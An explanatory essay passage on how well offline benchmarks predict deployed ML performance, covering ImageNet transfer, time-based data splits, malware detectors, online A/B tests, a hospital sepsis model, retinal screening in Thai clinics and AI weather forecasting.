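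Changes specific to a task often helped more. For diabetic eye disease, Fang and colleagues measured agreement with clinicians on a scale where 1 is perfect. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images alone added about 0.03. With larger images and extra data as well, ResNet-50 reached 0.896, while the deeper ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, reached 0.890. The winners of the public competition on this dataset scored 0.936 by combining several models and using more than 88,000 images from an earlier contest. The winning entry in the protein competition was a single DenseNet121, an older architecture, trained with a different method.

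How well ImageNet accuracy predicted performance also depended on the metric. On the melanoma dataset, where 8.8% of the images were positive, it predicted accuracy better than it predicted the competition's metric, which measures how well a model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones. A clinic that cares about finding the few melanomas therefore has less reason to rely on ImageNet accuracy.

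### Why the results conflict

ImageNot preserved the ranking exactly, but on four of the six practical datasets, models with higher ImageNet scores did almost no better. The evidence shows that some of the several possible explanations cannot fully account for this difference.

One possible explanation is that the practical tasks were too easy to separate good models from better ones. This is plausible for the satellite images, where every model above 60% on ImageNet scored more than 98.5%. It does not fit the eye disease or cassava tasks, because competitors found ways to do clearly better than any single architecture. On cassava leaves, three very different architectures scored between 88.8% and 89.5%, while a combination of models reached 91.3%.

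A narrow range of accuracies is another possible explanation. Leaving out weak models lowers a correlation because the accuracies span a smaller range while the scatter around the trend stays the same. This makes the slope harder to estimate but does not by itself flatten it. A narrow range also can't explain the contrast with ImageNot, because eight of the nine architectures tested there are also above 70% on ImageNet.

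Some rankings are fragile because the models' scores fall within a narrow range. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, compared twelve models that had learned mostly from unlabelled images and had ImageNet accuracies between 66.5% and 75.1%. On Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set, the top three stayed in order and no model moved more than three places. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same objects, the leader, DINO, fell to seventh and MoCo rose from third to first. DINO had led MoCo by 0.7 points on ImageNet but trailed it by 5.5 points on the renditions. A buyer could trust so small a lead only for pictures much like ImageNet's, and even then only a little.

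The evidence suggests that training method does not explain why Salaudeen and Hardt, who trained from scratch, got different results from Fang and colleagues, who fine-tuned. Fang and colleagues report that Tuggener and colleagues tested 500 architectures on another group of datasets and found ImageNet accuracy a poor guide when they trained from scratch and a better one when they fine-tuned.

Dataset size may matter more. ImageNot has about a million images, while the largest of the practical datasets has 46,372 for training. According to Salaudeen and Hardt, Kornblith and colleagues had also found that rankings of models trained from scratch did not carry over cleanly to some small, older datasets. None of these studies tested this by varying the size of a practical dataset. Size can't explain everything, because Kornblith and colleagues found a strong link with ImageNet when they fine-tuned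 models on datasets about the same size as Fang's.

Fang and colleagues think their results differ from Kornblith's because the images come from different sources. All twelve datasets in Kornblith's study came from the web, as ImageNet did. To check that their own procedure was not responsible, Fang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 part of that study and again found a strong correlation. Their practical datasets were also less similar to ImageNet than Kornblith's were, by a statistical measure. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) that web collections used for training are now so large that they may already include the kinds of images a test presents as unfamiliar. If so, a good result on web images is little evidence of how a model will perform on images that never appear on the web.

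The source explanation fits the averages better than the individual cases. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet but gave the steepest slope, while cassava leaves, in ordinary photographs, gave almost none. The satellite images in Miller and colleagues' study did not come from web searches either, yet models stayed on the line. However, Miller and colleagues compared accuracy on one task with accuracy on later images for the same task, while Fang and colleagues compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on a different task after further training. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies. A test on a company's own images can predict accuracy on next year's images well even where ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of both.

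Without such a test, a model's average result on other practical datasets can still be a better guide to its rank than its ImageNet accuracy, as it was for the camera-trap, eye disease, protein and cassava tasks when averaged over the other five practical datasets. For models that match images to text and need no further training, *LOVM* (2023) points out that ranking by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every task, although the true order changes from one dataset to another. It adds that methods using text to predict the order partly captured those changes.

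When higher ImageNet accuracy does not improve results on the target task, developers can choose a model on other grounds. In the cassava competition, MobileNet, an architecture designed for phones, scored 89.4%, while EfficientNet B4, which is more accurate on ImageNet, scored 89.5%. The organisers wanted a tool for farmers, for which the smaller model is probably the better choice.

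## Tests on data from industrial and field use

A company can test models on its own data instead of guessing whether ImageNet accuracy carries over, but the result still depends on how it selects and splits that data. Several research groups have built tests that present stored data as a deployed system would encounter it. These tests are all offline, so the models' answers affect nobody.

### How a random split lets a model learn from the future

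Most benchmarks split their data at random into training and test sets. This does no harm with handwritten digits, but with records that build up over time, the model trains on examples newer than many of the test items, which a deployed model never does.

Suppose a bank has a year of card payment records. Fake shops that each operate for a single month account for 60% of the frauds, and the other 40% follow lasting patterns, such as a run of large purchases abroad. Model A learns to recognise every fake shop in its training data and also catches half of the other frauds. Model B does not use shop names and catches 30% of the frauds at fake shops and 70% of the others.

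On a random split, almost every fake shop in the test data also appears in the training data. Model A catches 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80% of the frauds, and model B catches 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%. If the bank instead trains on January to October and tests on November and December, all the fake shops in the test are new, so model A catches 20% and model B still catches 46%. The bank will keep encountering new fake shops after launch, so the random split would have led it to choose the worse model.

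A random split can still be the right choice. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a large benchmark of tabular datasets, describes two people working with the same fraud data. One wants to find past frauds for an investigation. Her new cases come from the same period as her training data, so a random split matches her work and a time-based split would underestimate her model's performance. The other wants to stop frauds as they happen and needs a time-based split. In the bank example, the investigator should choose model A.

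### Industrial tables

Benchmark makers can split a dataset by time only if it has timestamps. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 tables that researchers commonly use to compare models. Eleven leaked information about the answers, 13 were synthetic or of unknown origin, and 25 held data that is not naturally tabular, such as images flattened into rows of numbers. Among the tables without such problems, 53 held data that was collected over time and may have drifted, but only 15 had timestamps.

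The academic tables were also narrow. Most had fewer than 60 columns, because public data often contain only summary information, whereas companies tend to use every signal they can record. One table for predicting flight delays, for example, gives little more than the airline and the two airports.

Rubachev and colleagues built a benchmark from eight datasets, all with time-based splits. Four came from Kaggle competitions and four from working systems at a large technology company. Those systems predict, for example, restaurant cooking times and the arrival of grocery couriers. The median dataset has 261 columns, compared with 10 to 23 in the five earlier benchmarks they reviewed.

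They then compared 18 models and training methods. The best on average were neural networks that convert each number into a richer representation, and gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Retrieval models, which look up similar rows in the training data and use their answers, had beaten gradient-boosted trees by a sizeable margin on earlier benchmarks, but here they did worse on average than a plain neural network.

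These results reflect both time and the larger number of columns. To isolate the effect of time, the team tested four models on time-based and random splits of the same datasets, keeping the training and test sets the same size. Scores were generally better on the random splits and varied less between training runs. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller on the time-based splits for six of the eight datasets, possibly because XGBoost had exploited leaked information about the future in the random splits.

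The change in scores may matter more to a buyer than the change in ranking. On the cooking-time data, the worst of the 18 methods had an error less than 2% above that of the best, so a company would have lost little accuracy by picking the wrong one. But if it promised customers the accuracy it had measured on a random split, it could fall short of that promise whichever model it chose.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, dispute part of the ranking reported by Rubachev and colleagues. Rubachev and colleagues used the most recent data before the test period as validation data, which is used to choose among versions of a model, so their models trained only on older rows. Cai and Ye still tested on later data but picked the validation rows at random, which let the models train on recent rows too. Performance improved, most of all for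 retrieval models, and the ranking moved closer to the one on older benchmarks. Random validation also made results less stable, so they designed a time-based alternative that keeps the newest rows for training.

Their result means that a company able to retrain on its latest data should not reject retrieval models because they did poorly on TabReD. It does not justify random test splits, since the test data still came from the latest period.

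### Later benchmarks for tables

*Beyond IID* presents BeyondArena, a benchmark that splits each dataset into training and test data according to its intended use. It contains 142 datasets, selected from 1,128, with random, time-based or grouped splits. A grouped split keeps all the rows from one hospital or customer together, so that the model is tested on hospitals or customers it has never seen.

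Splitting data by group can matter as much as splitting it by time. For two datasets that needed a grouped split, the team also tried a random one. Agreement between the two model rankings was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The team chose these datasets as examples, so others may be less sensitive to the choice of split.

BeyondArena also tests tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and then predict on a new one without further training. They did best on small datasets with random splits. Tuned conventional models beat them on large datasets, grouped datasets and datasets with time-based splits. The team attributed the time-based result mostly to size, because 57% of those datasets have more than 100,000 rows. Several of the benchmark's makers also develop foundation models, which makes the unfavourable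 results more credible.

Some studies of foundation models use existing realistic benchmarks but leave parts out. *TabDivER* (2026) tests on six of the eight TabReD datasets. It omits the two widest, which have more than 500 columns, because its baseline models cannot take that many. TabReD's makers wanted wide tables in the benchmark, and without these two the results do not show whether a company with 700 columns of data could use these models.

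How much performance a foundation model loses under distribution shift depends heavily on the shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several models on three datasets about home loans, voting and lead in children's blood. Every model scored lower on the shifted data, by 0.003 to 0.060. As in Miller and colleagues' image experiments, performance on familiar data was related to performance on shifted data.

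### Malware detectors and unrealistic tests

Malware detectors have an additional problem, because the people who write malicious software keep changing it. Researchers had nevertheless published detectors with F1 scores of up to 0.99. The F1 score combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, another name for sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two well-known malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, varying the dates of the training and test apps and the share of malicious apps. Estimates of the real share ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the team chose 10%. MaMaDroid's best published result came from data with 86% malware. In the table, each share applies to both training and test data.

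| Test conditions | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Both detectors still score well when only the dates or only the share of malware is corrected. The share of malware explains the high scores in the third row. If 90% of apps are malicious, a detector that flags every app has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 0.95, about the same as the two real detectors. With 10% malware, flagging every app would score only 0.18.

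The random split helps for the same reason as in the bank example. Malware comes in families of related programs, and a detector trained on one member of a family can often recognise the others. A random split puts members of nearly every family in the training data, but a deployed detector regularly has to classify programs from new families.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for testing Android malware detectors realistically. All training apps must be older than all test apps, and the share of malware in the test must match the share in use. Malicious and harmless apps must also come from the same period, because otherwise a detector can tell them apart by age, such as by their use of recently introduced Android functions. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, reweighting can correct for a wrong share of malware, but not for malware families missing from the test.

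To compare detectors as they age, the team averaged performance over time. If $s_k$ is a detector's F1 score in month $k$ of a test lasting $N$ months, its "area under time" is an average in which the first and last months count half:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1}{2} + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \frac{s_N}{2}\right).$$

Over 24 months, Drebin scored 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a deep-learning detector 0.64. Someone choosing by published scores would have picked MaMaDroid, the worst of the three. Drebin beat the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so a company that retrains often might prefer Drebin.

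That ranking did not hold either in *TESSERACT*'s extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), which used 259,230 apps and tested over four years instead of two. Drebin's F1 score fell from 0.85 on a random split to 0.47 on later apps, and the deep-learning detector's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The study also used fewer features and a new sample, so the longer period may not be the only reason for the reversal.

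### Whether security benchmarks have changed

Tests that follow these rules can still differ greatly. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) compared two Android datasets that both follow them and cover the same years. Five detectors consistently scored higher on one than on the other. One likely cause is how the datasets label malware. Both use VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, but the dataset with the higher scores counted an app as malware only if at least 15 products flagged it, while the other required four. Malware that 15 products recognise is probably easier to detect.

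The share of malware in a test set matters just as much for newer apps. Chow and colleagues built datasets from apps published between 2021 and 2023. Reducing the share of malware from 42% to 10% lowered Drebin's time-averaged F1 score from 0.59 to 0.43. The ranking of the five detectors hardly changed, but the gap between the best and the worst grew from 0.06 to 0.19. Tests with too much malware can therefore make the differences between detectors look smaller than they are.

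Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 Android malware datasets and found that 40 violated at least three of the group's own recommendations. Only seven had been tested with more than one time-based split, although a single cut-off date can happen to favor a particular detector. Beyond Android, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) observes that most security benchmarks have no usable time axis, and *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) still lists random splits and tuning on test data among the field's problems.

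Some newer benchmarks follow part of the advice. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 3.2 million files collected over 64 weeks, with the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing. But it has equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, which is useful for training but unrealistic for most deployments. It also excludes files whose status was unclear, much as ImageNet excludes images that workers disagreed about, although a deployed detector has to classify such files too. To partly compensate, the benchmark includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal initially missed.

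Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors for *EXE-Bench* on files from 2017 or earlier, then tested them on a random split and on files dated 2019 to 2022. The best detector, gradient-boosted trees using expert-designed features, fell from an F1 score of 0.99 on the random split to 0.78 on the later files. MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, fell from 0.99 to 0.52 and dropped from second place to below twentieth.

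The later files came from a different collection with only seven malware families, so age is not the only difference. Ponte and colleagues also had to rely on the dates inside the files, which malware authors can forge. In *AsmRAG* (2026), where all the test files come from one dataset, the score of a detector based on expert-designed features declined much less, from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months. Buyers should therefore ask how well a detector performs at the age it will reach before its next update.

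### Speech, images and video

Speech recognition shows a similar gap between standard tests and ordinary use. The usual metric is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that a system substitutes, deletes and inserts, and $N$ is the number of words actually spoken. In 2017, the best systems were reaching very low error rates on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports 5.5%, but also that 36 of the 40 test speakers appear in the training data. A grouped split by speaker would have prevented this. On CallHome, which contains calls between friends and family, the same system got 10.3% of words wrong and a human transcriber 6.8%.

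*WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three commercial speech recognition systems on real, spontaneous conversations and on a public benchmark. The error rates were significantly higher than the best published results. Part of the gap may arise because those results came from research systems built to do well on the benchmark. The conversations came from an internal dataset, so other researchers cannot easily check how typical they were.

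Recent speech benchmarks come closer to business use. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) contains 129 hours of customer-service calls in 14 English accents, newly recorded so that models are unlikely to have trained on them. Even systems with good average results did much worse on some accents than on others, so a company with many customers in one region needs the result for that accent. But the calls are role-played, and actors may not sound like customers who are angry or calling from a noisy street.

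An average word error rate also does not show which words a system gets wrong. *Contextual Earnings-22* (2026) notes that systems with similar error rates can differ substantially on the words that make a transcript useful. Fifty errors in 1,000 words give a rate of 5%, whether they affect filler words or the names of products customers are calling about.

*A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (Carvalho, Durupt and Grandvalet, 2023) found that DAGM, one of the most widely used datasets for testing factory inspection systems, consists of computer-generated textures with at most one defect each. One algorithm had already solved all ten of its categories, whereas no method had solved KolektorSDD2, a set of photographs of real products. Another popular dataset shows real steel sheets, but all of them are defective, so it cannot be used to measure how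 often a system would reject good steel.

Groh recommends building tests that vary the conditions under which experts expect models to fail. For detectors of deepfakes, which are AI-generated or manipulated recordings, one such condition is the number of people in a video. He cites WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring distribution shifts, as a benchmark that labels such conditions. With those labels, a buyer can look up the result for the conditions closest to its own instead of relying on the average.

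### What stored records leave out

Even a realistic split cannot recover outcomes that nobody recorded. A lender learns whether people default only if it gave them a loan. A model that does well on past loans may therefore do badly on applicants the lender used to reject, whose outcomes are missing from the data. If a bank blocked a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

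A deployed model can also affect the outcomes it predicts. If a navigation app forecasts a short journey on one road, it may send more drivers there and slow the traffic. Stored journey data therefore reflects the advice of the system then in use. Malware writers likewise adapt to current detectors, so a dataset of old malware, which records how they evaded earlier products, can't show how they would respond to a new one. To measure these effects, a company has to deploy the model, ideally in an online experiment that gives different models to randomly chosen users.

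## Measurements of deployed systems

In an online experiment, or A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to the current model or a new one, keeps that assignment on later visits, and compares an outcome such as purchases between the two groups. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the model.

Observing users alone does not show what causes their behavior. *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) textbook on online experiments, gives the example of Microsoft's Office 365. Subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay.

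Companies also rely on A/B tests because their staff are poor at predicting what will work. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they targeted, and for some measures at Bing and Google the share was 10% to 20%. Bing had a proposal to lengthen its advertisement headlines for more than six months before a developer tried it. The change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States.

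Detecting small effects takes many users. If a share $p$ of visitors book a room, a common rule of thumb for the number of visitors needed in each group to detect a change of $\delta$ in that share is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

With $p$ = 5%, detecting a rise to 5.05% takes about 3 million visitors per group, and detecting a rise to 5.01% takes about 76 million. Changes this small matter to large companies. *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024) describes a 0.2% gain in completed bookings as very significant and says that a new approach normally needs a statistically significant gain in an A/B test before the company launches it for everyone.

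### Booking.com

According to *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018), Booking.com used hundreds of machine learning models by 2018 and validated all of them in randomised experiments. In *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), the same researchers used these experiments to check their offline tests. They compared 23 pairs of models, each consisting of a model that had proved its value in an earlier experiment and a newer model that might replace it.

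For each pair of models, they calculated the newer model's relative gain in an offline metric, measured on stored data, and its relative gain in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book. For classifiers, the offline metric was the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For ranking models, the offline metric was the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result.

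The correlation between offline and business gains was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval of about −0.45 to 0.27. Because the sample is small, the interval is wide enough to include a weak positive relationship, but not a strong one. The sample covers only replacements for models that already worked, so it does not show that offline tests fail to separate a good model from a useless one. The researchers describe offline performance as "just a health check".

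They suggest several reasons for the missing correlation, summarised in Data Science Central's *Surprise*. One is saturation: after years of improvement, a better model may add little business value. Another is that a new model often makes the same predictions as the old one. Suppose the current model is right for 80% of users, and a new one corrects half of its mistakes but makes new ones for 5% of users. The new model is right for 85% of users, but the two models disagree for only 15%. Averaged over all users, the effect is only 15% as large as it is among users for whom the models disagree, so detecting it takes about 44 times as many users. Booking.com therefore limits such comparisons to users for whom the models disagree.

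Many offline tests also measure a proxy, such as clicks, instead of the outcome the company wants. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. Users clicked on them, presumably to compare, but the number of choices overwhelmed them and fewer people booked. *OptiCover* (2026) reported a similar problem with a system that picks cover photos for property listings. The system raised clicks on the home page by 1.5%, but on another page more clicks did not necessarily bring more bookings.

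The researchers' last explanation is that predictions can be accurate enough to unsettle people. Comparisons of accuracy also leave out speed. In *150 successful machine learning models*, acolyer recounts that Booking.com deliberately slowed its site in an experiment and found that a delay of about 30% reduced its conversion rate by around 0.5%. A more accurate model that responds more slowly could lose more bookings than it gains.

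### Search at Airbnb and Amazon

At Airbnb, offline and online gains rose together over several launches. Its engineers scored search models by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which rewards a model for placing the listing that the guest booked near the top. If the guest booked one listing and the model put it in position $j$, the score is

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)},$$

so first place earns 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place about 0.29. acolyer, in *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search*, a summary of a 2019 paper by Haldar and colleagues, describes how the company moved from decision trees to neural networks. Its first neural network did no better than the trees in bookings. The next version, which the engineers trained to improve NDCG directly, brought the first large gain. Later versions, including a simpler network with ten times as much training data, raised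 both NDCG and bookings further.

The agreement is partly a result of selection. The engineers report more failed attempts than successful ones, and a chart of launched models leaves out those that looked good offline but failed online. Later work at the company still fits the pattern. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) reports a 0.61% gain in guests with completed bookings, in line with its offline results.

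Amazon's evidence is stronger because it includes many comparisons. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of product-search models by interleaving, which mixes the results of two models in a single list and records which products people buy. It then calculated 36 offline metrics on about two million stored queries and counted how often each metric favoured the model that sold more units.

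The best metrics, which used records of what people had bought, identified the online winner in 94% of the 114 pairs and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant online difference. Metrics that used an estimated probability of purchase identified the winner in only 62% to 75% of all pairs, although they were also based on purchases and stable from query to query. Neither realistic data nor a stable metric is therefore enough to ensure agreement with online results.

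The Amazon and Booking.com results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues asked only which model was better, while the Booking.com team asked whether larger offline gains led to larger business gains. Amazon's best metrics also counted the same thing as its business metric, whereas some of Booking.com's models predicted something only loosely related to bookings.

### Recommender systems

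Research on recommender systems has usually found a larger gap. Jannach and Jugovac (2019), in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, reviewed studies that compared algorithms both offline and with users. In most of them, the most accurate model offline was not the most successful online. They say that offline metrics may still predict business value, but that each business has to check this for itself.

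*ZoRRO* (Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of recommending articles at the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. The ZoRRO method recommends articles that are recent and similar to those a reader has opened, and needs no training. The other two are NRMS, a neural network, and a rule that recommends the most popular articles. The study compared them on a public benchmark built from the newspaper's logs, then in a six-day A/B test on its website in November 2024.

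| Method | AUC on the benchmark (%) | Click rate on the website |
|---|---|---|
| ZoRRO | 63.80 | 4.19% |
| NRMS | 62.46 | 4.33% |
| Most popular articles | 59.70 | 2.96% |

Both models beat the popularity rule in both tests, but ZoRRO scored higher on the benchmark and NRMS got more clicks in the live test. The benchmark came from the same newspaper and the same kind of reader, so it was about as realistic as stored data can be, yet it still could not reliably rank two models 1.3 points apart. Choosing ZoRRO for its benchmark score would have meant about 3% fewer clicks, but ZoRRO runs more than 600 times faster. The choice made a larger difference to what people read. The news category made up 47% of ZoRRO's recommendations, compared with 21% of those from NRMS.

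Offline metrics predicted online results better at OTTO, a German online shop. Wilm and Normann (2025, *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*) trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They split users at random into five groups, each with a different balance, and recorded 26.5 million impressions. The offline metric for clicks was recall at 20, the share of clicked items that the model placed in its top 20. A 1% rise in this metric came with a 0.9% rise in the click rate and a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order. The click metric multiplied by the order metric predicted units sold.

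All five groups used versions of a single model, so the experiment shows that these metrics can guide that model's tuning. The metrics might still rank differently designed models incorrectly, as the newspaper's benchmark did.

Some of the gap between offline and online results comes from the rest of the system. *PAIR* (2026) describes a model that finds candidate profiles for LinkedIn's recommendations. Its large offline gain shrank in the A/B test because a second model, which the engineers had left unchanged, selected the candidates to show. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) likewise found that offline metrics tracked advertising revenue less closely at the first stage of selection than at a later one.

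Engineering mistakes can also cause the gap. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that engineers scored the same user sessions offline and on the live system, and found many bugs in the live software by examining the differences. They also found that testing on only a sample of the negative examples raised the offline AUC and made it a worse guide to online results. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compared several offline designs against much fuller records of users' preferences and found that none was consistently best.

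### A sepsis model in an American hospital

Hospitals cannot test models as freely as websites can, so most field evidence in medicine comes from comparing a model's past predictions with what happened to the patients. The best-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health record software to many American hospitals, developed it and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

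*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays (7%), and the model's AUC was 0.63.

At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false, and the model missed the other 1,709 cases. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it flagged had not received prompt antibiotics from their doctors. Epic objected that hospitals have to adjust the threshold to their own patients. Adjusting it could change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

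According to the health news site STAT, Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe the older version.

A later study at the same hospital found one reason a sepsis model can look better on stored records than it is at the bedside. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined about 77,000 hospital stays. The Epic model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted its predictions from the whole stay, and 0.62 when they counted only those from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after doctors had ordered a blood culture, the model did little better than guessing. Like the skin cancer classifier that relied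 on doctors' ink marks, it was partly detecting that doctors already suspected the disease, so its score on stored records overstated how useful it would be to them.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease failed differently, often producing no result. It had done well on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2019) reported in *Deep Learning versus Human Graders for Classifying Diabetic Retinopathy Severity in a Nationwide Screening Program* that it caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's own graders. All 25,326 images in that test were clear enough to grade.

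Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) then observed its use in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*. Nurses took the photographs, often in a hurry. Only two clinics had a screening room that staff could darken to widen patients' pupils. During the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too low in quality to grade. Nurses sometimes considered these images good enough to read, but the study's rules required them to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also delayed the results.

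Refusing to grade a poor image is safer than guessing, but accuracy measured only on gradable images leaves out the refusals. If a system refuses 21% of images and grades 95% of the rest correctly, only about 75% of all images get a correct grade.

The researchers changed the rules so that specialists would review ungradable images before deciding on a referral. A larger study at nine clinics followed, *Real-time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme* (2022), again led by Ruamviboonsuk. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for specialists who reviewed the images. The earlier accuracy figure had been a fair guide to how well the system judged images, but a poor one to how many patients would get a judgement and how much time and travel that would take.

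### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting has the clearest example of a benchmark that closely resembles real use. WeatherBench 2, which Stephan Rasp and colleagues released in 2023, scores forecasts of global weather in 2020 from models trained on earlier years. It compares them mainly with ERA5, a record of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reconstructs from observations and a physical model. The data need no human labels, and forecasts do not affect the weather they predict.

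Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a leading AI weather model, on data up to 2017. In *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting*, Remi Lam and colleagues (2023) reported that it was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time.

The benchmark still differs from daily forecasting because ERA5 includes some observations made after a forecast starts, which a live system cannot have. In *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2024), Zied Ben Bouallègue and colleagues removed this advantage from another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by starting it from the Centre's real-time estimate of the weather. The model was still about as accurate as the physics-based forecast, although its forecasts grew smoother with time and understated the strength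 of tropical cyclones.

In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model operationally alongside its physics-based one. It reported that the AI model did better on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, by up to 20%. AI models' advantage in tests on stored weather data therefore carried over to live use, at least on average.

The averages hide a weakness that results partly from the usual metric, the root mean squared error,

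$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(f_i - o_i)^2},$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast at place $i$, $o_i$ is the actual value, and $w_i$ adjusts for the area that each grid point covers. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two towns. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 half the time and 3,200 the other half, an average of 1,600. A forecast of 20 metres per second in both towns always has a total of 800. It scores better, but it never warns of a storm.

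In *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes*, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the AI models on record heat, cold and wind. The Centre's physics-based forecast was more accurate than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model at nearly all lead times. The AI models tended to forecast too few records and to understate them, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Record-breaking weather is by definition absent from the data an AI model has learned from, whereas a physics-based model can calculate conditions that have never occurred. An agency that chose by average error would pick an AI model, but one responsible for heatwave warnings has good reason to run both kinds.

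### Confounding and selective publication

A field study that doesn't assign models at random can seldom separate the causes of a disappointing result. In Michigan, the patients, the definition of sepsis and the timing of the predictions could all have differed from those in Epic's own tests, and one hospital's records can't show how much each contributed. In the Thai clinics, lighting, cameras and time pressure varied together.

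A hospital's sepsis alerts can change the outcomes they predict. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. A hospital can avoid this by first running the model without showing anyone its predictions.

A/B tests avoid confounding, but their results can be biased if one group's experience affects the other's. If a new ranking model sends its users to the best-value hotels, for example, those hotels fill up and the control group finds fewer rooms there. The new model then looks better in the test than it will be once everybody uses it. A test that lasts a few days or weeks may also be too short to show whether users tire of a model's recommendations.

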